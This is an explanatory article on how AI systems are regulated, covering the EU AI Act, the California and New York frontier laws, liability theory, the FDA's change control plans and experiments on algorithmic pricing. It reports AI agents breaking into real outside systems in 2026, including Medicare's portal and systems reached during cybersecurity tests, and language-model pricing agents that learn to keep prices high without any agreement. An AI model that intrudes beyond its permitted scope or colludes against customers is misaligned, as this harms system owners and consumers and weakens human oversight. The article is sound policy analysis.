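# Regulating autonomous learning systems: why laws are proposed, how researchers and regulators write them together, and which institutions could apply them worldwide

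## What is an autonomous learning system, and how are rules for it made?

An autonomous learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data and can act without a person approving each step. Its makers choose a general structure and a goal, rather than writing out how the program should turn inputs into outputs. A training procedure then adjusts the program over many examples until its outputs come close to the goal. These programs read medical images, rank job applications, steer cars and write software, and some now carry out entire tasks online.

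Governments started to write laws for these systems in the early 2020s. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law in the world according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. California and New York passed narrower laws in 2025 for the companies that build the most capable models.

The Act uses the term "AI system", which covers somewhat more than learning systems. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system must infer how to produce its outputs to qualify. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis therefore count, even though engineers wrote specialists' knowledge into them by hand and they learned nothing from data. Software that only executes rules written by people does not count. The definition also requires little autonomy. A program that needs a person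 to supply every input still qualifies, provided that nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. In policy debate, people usually reserve "autonomous" for systems that choose and carry out actions themselves.

### Training, testing and deployment

Developers building a model to read chest scans for signs of lung cancer, for example, begin with old scans that a radiologist has marked as showing a tumour or not. The model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are more or less random at the start. In a training method called supervised learning, a computer runs a batch of scans through the function, compares the outputs with the radiologist's marks, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

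The finished model contains no written instruction such as "a tumour looks like this", so an inspector has to test it rather than check it by reading the code. For this reason, *Article 3* of the AI Act, which the European Commission has put online, defines three separate sets of data. Training data are used to fit the model's parameters. Validation data are used to tune the settings that training leaves alone and to catch overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its examples and does badly on new ones. Testing data provide an independent evaluation before the product reaches the market. The result applies to scans like those in the test set, and a hospital with an older scanner or younger patients may get different results.

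Deployment is when the model goes into use. The company that builds the scan reader and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. The provider also sets the system's intended purpose, which the Commission's guidelines distinguish from the system's internal objective. For the scan reader, the objective might be to match the radiologists' marks with as few errors as possible, while the intended purpose might be to give a second opinion on adult patients in a screening programme. A system can do well on its objective and still fail its intended purpose, for instance if the hospital uses the scan reader on children.

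An agent is a different sort of product, usually built around a language model. The model learns first by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and then, in most cases, by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Developers place the model inside a program that gives it tools. If a user asks for a train ticket, the model produces an instruction to open a web page, and the program opens the page and returns its contents to the model. The model then produces the next instruction, and the cycle repeats until the program has paid for the ticket. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led jointly by researchers in Beijing and at the University of Cambridge, defines an agent as a system that plans and executes tasks of many steps, uses tools, and needs relatively little human intervention.

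For rule-makers, the two products differ in what can be tested. The scan reader has one type of input and one type of output, and a radiologist reviews the output before it affects the patient. A tester can collect a thousand scans and count the errors. The agent meets web pages that nobody has seen in advance, its actions change the world as it works, and early mistakes affect later steps. If each step of a fifty-step task succeeds 99 times in 100, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, the whole task succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude that controlling which data such systems may read is not enough, and that someone must also control what they may do at the moment they act.

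### How a deployed system changes

A product can change after it has passed its tests, most obviously through retraining. If the scan reader keeps learning from a hospital's own scans, it may give a different answer in June to an image it read in January, and two hospitals that bought the same product will gradually end up with different versions. The Commission's guidelines call this capacity adaptiveness and treat it as optional, so a model whose parameters never change after sale is still an AI system under the Act.

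More often, the parameters stay fixed during use and the provider releases a new version. Behaviour then changes all at once for every customer who takes the update, but the provider can test the new version first. Companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) may have little control over when this happens.

A system can also gain memory or tools without any change to its parameters. An agent may keep notes from earlier tasks and read them later, or be given access to a bank account. Suppose the hospital connects the scan reader to its appointment system, so that a positive reading automatically books a biopsy. The old test results are still accurate, but a false alarm that used to take up two minutes of a radiologist's time now sends a healthy person to have tissue removed. The World Internet Conference report attributes much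 of the recent progress in frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) to this combination of model, tools and surroundings, so a test of the model alone can miss a good part of what the finished system can do.

The AI Act calls legally significant changes to a system "substantial modifications". These are changes after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose.

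### Kinds of rule, and where they are written

Lawmakers can intervene before a system goes into use, while it is in use, or after it has done harm, and they can also ban it.

Medicines and aircraft generally need approval before use. The AI Act's equivalent for high-risk systems is a conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some products, an outside testing organisation, called a notified body, must take part. In many other cases, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body approves the system.

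Duties during use require a company to monitor its system after release. Under the AI Act, providers must collect and review experience from the system's use, and the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health and an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both that law and California's rely on disclosure and reporting, and neither requires a licence before release.

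Liability works after harm occurs, through courts and insurers, by making whoever is responsible pay for it. It is attractive because no official needs to know beforehand what a safe system looks like, but fault can be difficult to prove. When a system that reads scans misses a tumour, the fault may lie with the model, with the radiologist who trusted it, or with the hospital that used it on the wrong patients.

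Bans suit uses that lawmakers consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The AI Act now prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The ninth prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies to systems built for this purpose, and to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Even this ban therefore requires a technical judgement about what is adequate for a given model.

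That sort of decision is rarely written into the statute, the law that a parliament passes. Binding regulations rank below the statute, and a regulator can make them where the legislature has given it that power. Next comes guidance, in which the regulator explains how it reads the law. The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Technical standards are more detailed and usually come from a standards body. A code of practice is often used until a standard exists.

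These layers differ in legal force more than their similar wording suggests. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that a provider who follows an official EU "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it complies unless someone shows otherwise. A provider who follows the code of practice for general-purpose models gets no such presumption, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool. Elsewhere, most rules for these models are even less binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Precise definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy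 papers, where they have the least effect.

### The stages of a rule

Politicians and senior officials first set priorities, while companies, researchers and campaign groups press their own concerns. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, prohibiting a small group and controlling a larger, high-risk group. During the next stage, drafting, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models.

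In an American state, legislators write the bill and the governor can bargain over it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had already agreed to changes, which she signed on 27 March 2026. They brought the law close to California's and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for a repeat offence, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

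Someone then has to turn general duties into measurable requirements, which requires technical knowledge. Suppose a model that reads medical scans has a duty to be "accurate" and is tested on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. If it finds 45 of the tumours and raises 95 false alarms among the 950 healthy patients, it is right on 900 scans, an accuracy of 90 per cent. A model that calls every scan healthy would score 95 per cent but find no tumours. A workable requirement must therefore set levels for at least two measures, the share of tumours found (here 45 of 50) and the share of healthy people correctly cleared (855 of 950). It must also state which patients and scanners the test set has to represent. There is no equally settled list of measures for an agent that books travel or writes code.

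In the EU, two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, do most of this work, and their committees draw on experts from industry and research. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, but the committees missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

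National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the EU's AI Act, while the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, and says most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services registers large developers and oversees incident reporting, while the attorney general announced a unit on 17 November 2026 to enforce the state's RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

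Lawmakers have tended to revise these rules early, although revision is in theory the last stage. New York rewrote its law before it took effect. The EU did much the same for high-risk systems with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals attribute a heavier burden than expected to standards and national authorities not being ready on time. The amendment delayed full application of the AI Act from August 2027 to August 2028. A scan reader sold as a medical device would normally be among the last systems to which the high-risk rules apply, though existing medical device law covers it in the meantime.

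### The position in December 2026

The American state laws target large developers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. New York adopted the same figure, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which starts in 2027, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

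The main federal act so far is an executive order of 11 December 2025. It directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but it does not by itself repeal those laws. China has no single AI statute and regulates mainly by type of service, through measures from its internet regulator. The EU dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

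| Jurisdiction | Scope | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Banned practices; high-risk systems; transparency; general-purpose models | Bans from 2 February 2025; general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; most other rules from 2 August 2026; high-risk uses from 2 December 2027; high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 |
| California: SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | January 2026 |
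| New York: RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California; registration and 72-hour incident reports for large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI, and labelling rules | Generative AI services offered to the public; labels on AI-generated content | 15 August 2023; 1 September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; existing regulators apply the law of their own sectors | None |
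| US federal level | No frontier AI statute; bills only, plus the executive order on state laws | Order signed 11 December 2025 |

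## Why might such systems need laws of their own?

A hospital that uses a learning system to read medical scans must already comply with medical device law, data protection law and negligence law, even if its country has no AI statute. Airlines, banks and online shops that use learning systems are similarly bound by existing laws. Anyone proposing a new law for these systems therefore has to show what existing laws miss. Philosophers and lawyers were trying to do this well before there were many such systems to regulate.

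### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle, which most people accept in daily life, that it is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies in the operating manual how it will behave, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the consequences of that behaviour. For example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault because nobody who buys a candle expects to have to control an explosion.

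A manual cannot list what a machine will do while the machine is still learning. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to steer. The rover then drives into a hole, although the operator on Earth gave no command that caused this. The programmer can argue that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. In another of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money.

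Better engineering would not solve the problem, because the lift learns by trial and error while it carries passengers, which makes some errors unavoidable. A proof that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible would not guarantee the wait on any particular afternoon. Human supervision is also limited, because nobody can follow sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time, and the lung-cancer program in a third example was intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Matthias concluded that society would keep using such machines anyway, and would face a growing class of accidents for which it could not justly hold anyone responsible.

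Matthias's argument is stronger on blame than on compensation. He treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, but courts often make people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Employers pay for their staff's negligence, and in many countries the manufacturer of a defective product pays without proof of carelessness. A legislature can extend this kind of liability to learning systems without settling who deserves blame. Philosophers also dispute whether the responsibility gap exists, the question that *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* addresses. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning.

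His examples also don't fully fit today's products. Most agents run on language models whose parameters stay fixed during use, so their unexpected behavior now comes more from unfamiliar web pages than from anything they learn while running.

### Why AI is hard to supervise

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) raised the concern that someone harmed by a learning system might have nobody to sue. Courts usually limit liability to harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. They may also treat an unexpected later event as a "superseding cause", which releases whoever made the first mistake. Scherer feared that a court might see a system's experience after sale in this way.

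He illustrated the point with C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer tissue. It found that the supportive tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's outcome better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Customers pay for discoveries like this, so developers have a commercial reason to build systems that surprise them. Developers intend such a system to be unpredictable in general, but do not foresee its specific actions.

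Scherer also distinguished a local loss of control, in which the person legally in charge can no longer control a system, from a general loss, in which no human can. Ordinary software can cause a local loss, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs caused a large and very rapid fall in share prices. An exchange can at least in theory reverse such trades, which is not possible with a surgical operation.

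Scherer thought that regulators would also find it hard to supervise AI systems before they are in use, because of how people develop software. Nuclear plants and chemical works need land, expensive equipment and staff on site, so a regulator knows whom to inspect and where. AI development can be discreet, since a programmer needs little more than a computer. It can be diffuse, with contributors in many countries, and discrete, meaning that people design the components at different times without coordinating. It is often opaque, because companies keep their code secret. Scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning tools, had received more than 18,000 modifications by April 2015. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes to it, and none of them could know which products would later include their work.

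Scherer nevertheless believed that laws could regulate AI. He expected the need for money and computing power to concentrate the most important work in large, visible companies, and pointed to Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind for $500 million in 2014. He was right about frontier models, which take so much computation to train that California and New York can aim their laws at a few developers.

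The prediction holds less well after release. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it, and a regulator again cannot find the contributors. This is one reason to place some duties on the developer before release, when nobody yet knows all the ways customers will use the model. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) takes this broader approach and considers the risks of AI as a technology as well as those of particular applications.

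### The economic case

Economists would usually begin with harm to outsiders. Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $10 million in lost sales and prevent an expected $30 million of harm to other people. If the company would bear only $5 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation, it saves $5 million by skipping the tests, but society as a whole is $20 million worse off.

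Full liability would correct this, since a company that expected to pay the whole $30 million would run the tests. But victims may not know that software played a part in a decision, or may each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, found it unsurprising that lawmakers in the United States and the EU had turned to regulating risks in advance, given how poorly some AI harms fit the traditional liability model. She also warned that risk regulation has its own shortcomings.

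Buyers may be unable to judge safety even when they are the ones at risk. Even hospitals, which employ specialists and buy equipment carefully, can misjudge a tool. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool tested well but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If buyers cannot tell a good tool from a bad one, a developer who spends more on safety cannot charge more for it.

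Competition discourages caution. Two developers might both prefer to test for another month, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers. Each therefore releases early, even though both would accept a rule that made them wait. The strength of this pressure depends on the product. Airlines compete fiercely, but they have a strong commercial reason to be careful because a crash drives passengers away. A developer has less commercial reason to be careful if its product harms strangers or does damage that nobody traces back to it.

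Each of these problems calls for a different remedy. The US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, or NAIAC (2023), described matching the intervention to the harm as a mainstay of regulatory analysis. Published test results might be enough for a hospital choosing between two systems for reading medical scans, but they do little for a pedestrian, who has no say in which driving system a passing car uses.

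Critics reply that regulation can damage the competition it is supposed to improve, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $1 million assessment would cost a company with $5 million in annual sales 20 per cent of its revenue, but a company with $1 billion only 0.1 per cent. Large companies can absorb this cost and may even welcome it, because it keeps smaller rivals out. The revenue thresholds in California and New York meet most of this objection for frontier models. They would not work for medical software, because a small company's scan-reading program can miss as many tumours as a large company's. Lawmakers can simplify the paperwork for medical software or pay for shared testing facilities, but they cannot sensibly exempt small companies from showing that their products work.

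### Price-fixing without an agreement

Competition law is a good test of whether new rules are needed. It is more than a century old, has experienced enforcers, and applies to companies whether people or programs set their prices. Its main tool against cartels is a ban on agreements between competitors, but in 2020 a group of economists showed that simple learning programs could keep prices high without such an agreement.

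*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each let a program set its price. In every round, each program picked one of fifteen prices, from just below the competitive level to just above what a monopolist would charge. With costs set at 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price roughly 1.9. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate. Their only input was the two prices from the previous round.

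The programs used Q-learning, a method that fills in a table by trial and error. The table has a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each of the 15 prices the program could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

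new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ, here 0.95 for each round of delay, sets how much future profits count. At first the programs chose prices at random, then gradually experimented less and more often chose the price with the highest number in the relevant row. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

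They measured the result as a profit gain, on a scale where 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the profit of a perfect cartel. If a firm would earn $100 under competition and $150 in a cartel, a gain of 85 per cent means it earned $142.50. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

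High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. The researchers therefore forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single round. In a typical case, where both had been charging 1.78, the other program then dropped its price to about 1.54. Prices climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut reduced the discounted profits of the firm that made it, by around 3 to 4 per cent. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then restore the high price. When the researchers made them give little weight to future profits, so that later punishment hardly mattered, the profit gain fell to as little as 16 per cent. Rounding prices to the fifteen permitted values could account for about 12 points of that.

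The main reason to doubt that this experiment matters in practice is that learning was slow. In the middle of the range of settings, it took an average of 850,000 rounds. Sellers who changed prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and sellers who changed them every minute would need about nineteen months, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Evidence from real markets is suggestive but less direct. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany. They could not see which stations used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. After adoption, margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at stations without them. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. We would expect these results if the software weakened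 competition, but they do not show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

Language models remove the delay. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents built on GPT-4 into nearly the same market. Each agent received the recent prices, its own sales, its notes from the previous round and a plain-English instruction to maximise long-run profit. The prompt did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program. Prices settled above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

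The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, running each 21 times. One repeated the instruction that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other included the point that charging less than a competitor typically sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to markedly higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

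To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to earlier rounds and replaced the agents' notes. Sentences about avoiding a price war raised the next price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The written plans affected the prices, which researchers cannot assume with a language model. The main pattern also held with the newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) similarly reports that agents in a market with several products divided the products between them. All of these markets are much simpler than real ones, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

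American cartel law requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and EU law requires an agreement or a concerted practice. Lawyers have good reasons to insist on this, because a shopkeeper who matches the price in a competitor's window is behaving normally, and a judge could hardly order her to stop looking. Investigators therefore search for evidence of communication, such as emails or a meeting in a hotel. In these experiments there was no communication. There may be no guilty intention either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not. Several merchants could each receive that assurance, use the same model in good faith and end up overcharging their customers.

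Prosecutors have not accepted this as an excuse. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. He is surely right that companies should understand their pricing software, but a company may understand it fully and still have made no agreement with its competitors.

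State legislatures have started to change the law, mostly to address shared programs that act as go-betweens for competitors. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes cartel cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. In 2025, New York passed a law against landlords setting rents with software that pools information from several property owners. Neither law clearly covers two firms whose separate programs learn only from each other's public prices.

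A rule for that case would probably have to concern the software rather than the agreement. Unlike with human managers, regulators can copy a pricing program, force a price cut and watch what happens, as Calvano and colleagues did. They would have to test the program with the retailer's actual instructions, since one or two sentences in a prompt can change the price. The rule would amend competition law, without requiring a general statute on AI, and people who understand the software would enforce it.

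### The agent incidents of 2026

Much of the objection that existing law is enough still holds after the price-fixing case. Laws against fraud, discrimination and negligence apply whatever tool the offender used. Judges know how to interpret these laws, which cover inventions nobody has thought of yet and do not depend on a definition of AI. On this view, a legislature should wait until a real case exposes a gap and then fill it.

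In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Between 30 July and 9 September of that year, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told the exercise was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

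Commentators disagree about what to call this. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the description "going rogue" but accept that the systems pose risks. For the owner of a computer that an agent has entered, finding out quickly matters more than the label.

Existing law did apply, though awkwardly. Computer misuse laws generally punish deliberate intrusion, but a company whose agent breaks into a system during a test may not have intended it to. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas give investigators access to documents, but they are an indirect way to deal with an intrusion into someone else's computer.

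The clearer gap is in notification. The Australian government learned of a breach in its own system only after about three months. New York's 72-hour reporting duty would not have helped, because it does not begin until January 2027, and a duty in one American state does not guarantee that a victim abroad is told. A requirement to inform the affected owner promptly would be a modest addition to the law, and nobody would first have to decide whether the agent was malfunctioning, misaligned or badly configured.

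### When to act, and on how much evidence

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change it cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

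Pricing software shows the risks of regulating both too early and too late. A legislature that acted on the 2020 experiments might have written rules for programs that learn slowly by trial and error, perhaps with limits on how they experiment. Those rules would have missed language models, which arrive already trained and respond to the wording of a prompt. Waiting also has a drawback, because every company that adopts generative AI for pricing has more to lose from a later ban. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have already adopted it.

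The risk of regulating the wrong thing is therefore a better argument against detailed early rules than against early rules in general. A duty to keep records of an agent's actions, or to report a break-in, is a relatively small burden if it turns out to be unnecessary, and a legislature can repeal it without forcing an industry to rebuild. A requirement to use a particular training method would be far harder to defend.

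Researchers also dispute how much evidence should come before a rule. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argued that policy should rest on scientific understanding rather than hype. They also wanted policy to help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

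Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agreed that evidence is irreplaceable but warned against setting the standard of evidence too high. They cited tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence helped delay regulation and protect those industries. AI companies hold much of the relevant information, so a regulator that must prove harm before it can demand data may never obtain the proof. Casper and colleagues therefore proposed that the first rules should help governments identify and study risks. They set out fifteen such goals and found substantial room for improvement in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

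The historical comparison uses only tobacco and fossil fuels, where the warnings proved right, and a fair count would include warnings that came to nothing. Still, the two groups are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since both want governments to require or encourage the production of evidence. They differ mainly on what governments should do in the meantime, and a single standard of proof is unlikely to suit every risk. If a pricing program overcharges people for a year, a court can order refunds. If the harm would be irreversible, waiting for proof means letting it happen first, so there is a stronger case for acting on less evidence.

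Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a more recent objection, about priorities, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available despite efforts to limit their spread, and they expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. On that view, a government that concentrates on a few developers neglects the hospitals, courts and companies that will have to live with the results. The three researchers call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central, along with serious reform of institutions. They are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit the technology to suit them. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to make testing faster.

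This argument is strong on where to put effort but weaker as a case against legislation. Many measures that would make institutions more resilient, such as reforming drug trials, require changes to the law. Resilience also depends on information that developers hold. The operators of the Medicare portal, for example, could not respond to the June breach until someone told them about it. Resilience offers little to customers when every seller's software keeps prices up, because they have no cheaper shop to go to.

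## How can a rule bind a system that changes after approval?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device based on tests of a particular version. This is enough for a hip implant, because the implants that surgeons fit next year will match the one tested. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that a scan reader that keeps learning could by then differ from the version the FDA reviewed.

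If a regulator forbade all changes after approval, hospitals would have to keep using a model that its maker knows how to improve. The frozen model might also stop being safe if the hospital bought a new scanner. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, concludes that evidence of safety is useful only in the setting it was meant for, and that nobody can establish safety once and for all.

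A regulator could instead require a new application for every change. But if a review takes five months and the manufacturer retrains its model every three, the version on sale will always be out of date. Lawmakers have mostly looked for something in between, either approving changes in advance or making a named company responsible for whatever the system later does.

### Approving the changes in advance

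The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with the device. The agency raised the idea in 2019 and authorised the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote the plans into law at the end of 2022. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan can make the changes the plan covers without filing a new application.

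FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, how often they will happen, whether a person or the software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed pass marks and inform users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

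Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours on adults' chest scans. It tests the first version on 2,400 scans not used in training, 400 with a tumour and 2,000 without. The software finds 368 of the tumours, a sensitivity of 92 per cent, and correctly clears 1,800 of the scans without one, a specificity of 90 per cent. Under its plan, the company may retrain the model on new scans of adults from approved scanners. It may release the new version only if sensitivity is at least 90 per cent and specificity at least 87 per cent, after allowing for chance.

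In June, the company retrains the model on 20,000 new scans. The new version finds 376 of the tumours (94 per cent) and clears 1,780 of the healthy patients (89 per cent). With this many test scans, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points for sensitivity and 1.4 for specificity, so both figures stay above their floors even at the bottom of the range. The company records the results, updates the instructions, tells the hospitals and releases the new version without FDA reviewing it first.

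In September, the company adds scans of teenagers to the training data. Sensitivity rises to 95 per cent and specificity to 91 per cent, and the company wants to sell the new version for patients aged twelve and over. It needs a new authorisation despite the better scores, because the plan covers only adults. The company also could not use the plan to release a version with a sensitivity of 97 per cent but a specificity of only 85 per cent.

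FDA gives examples of changes that a manufacturer's plan does not cover. In one, a manufacturer retrains software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it starts. Although the model's sensitivity and false alarm rate have not changed, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise the prediction because the plan contains no method for testing it. In another, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but must go back to FDA because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A company that departs from its plan risks having the device seized.

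Setting the floors requires medical as well as statistical judgement. The company's test set contains far more tumours than a screening programme would. If 100 of every 10,000 people screened have a tumour, the June update will find two more tumours and raise 99 more false alarms. Some doctors would reject that trade-off, but once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release the update without asking them.

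The choice of baseline is just as important. If each version could be two points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower the software's sensitivity from 92 per cent to 82 without breaking the limit. In its patient-monitor example, FDA avoids this by comparing the retrained model with the original device. The makers of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, partly followed this approach when they updated it under an authorised plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the original targets for overall sensitivity and specificity, but the protocol compared results for subgroups of patients with those of the previous version. If later updates follow the same protocol, results for a small group could get slightly worse with each update.

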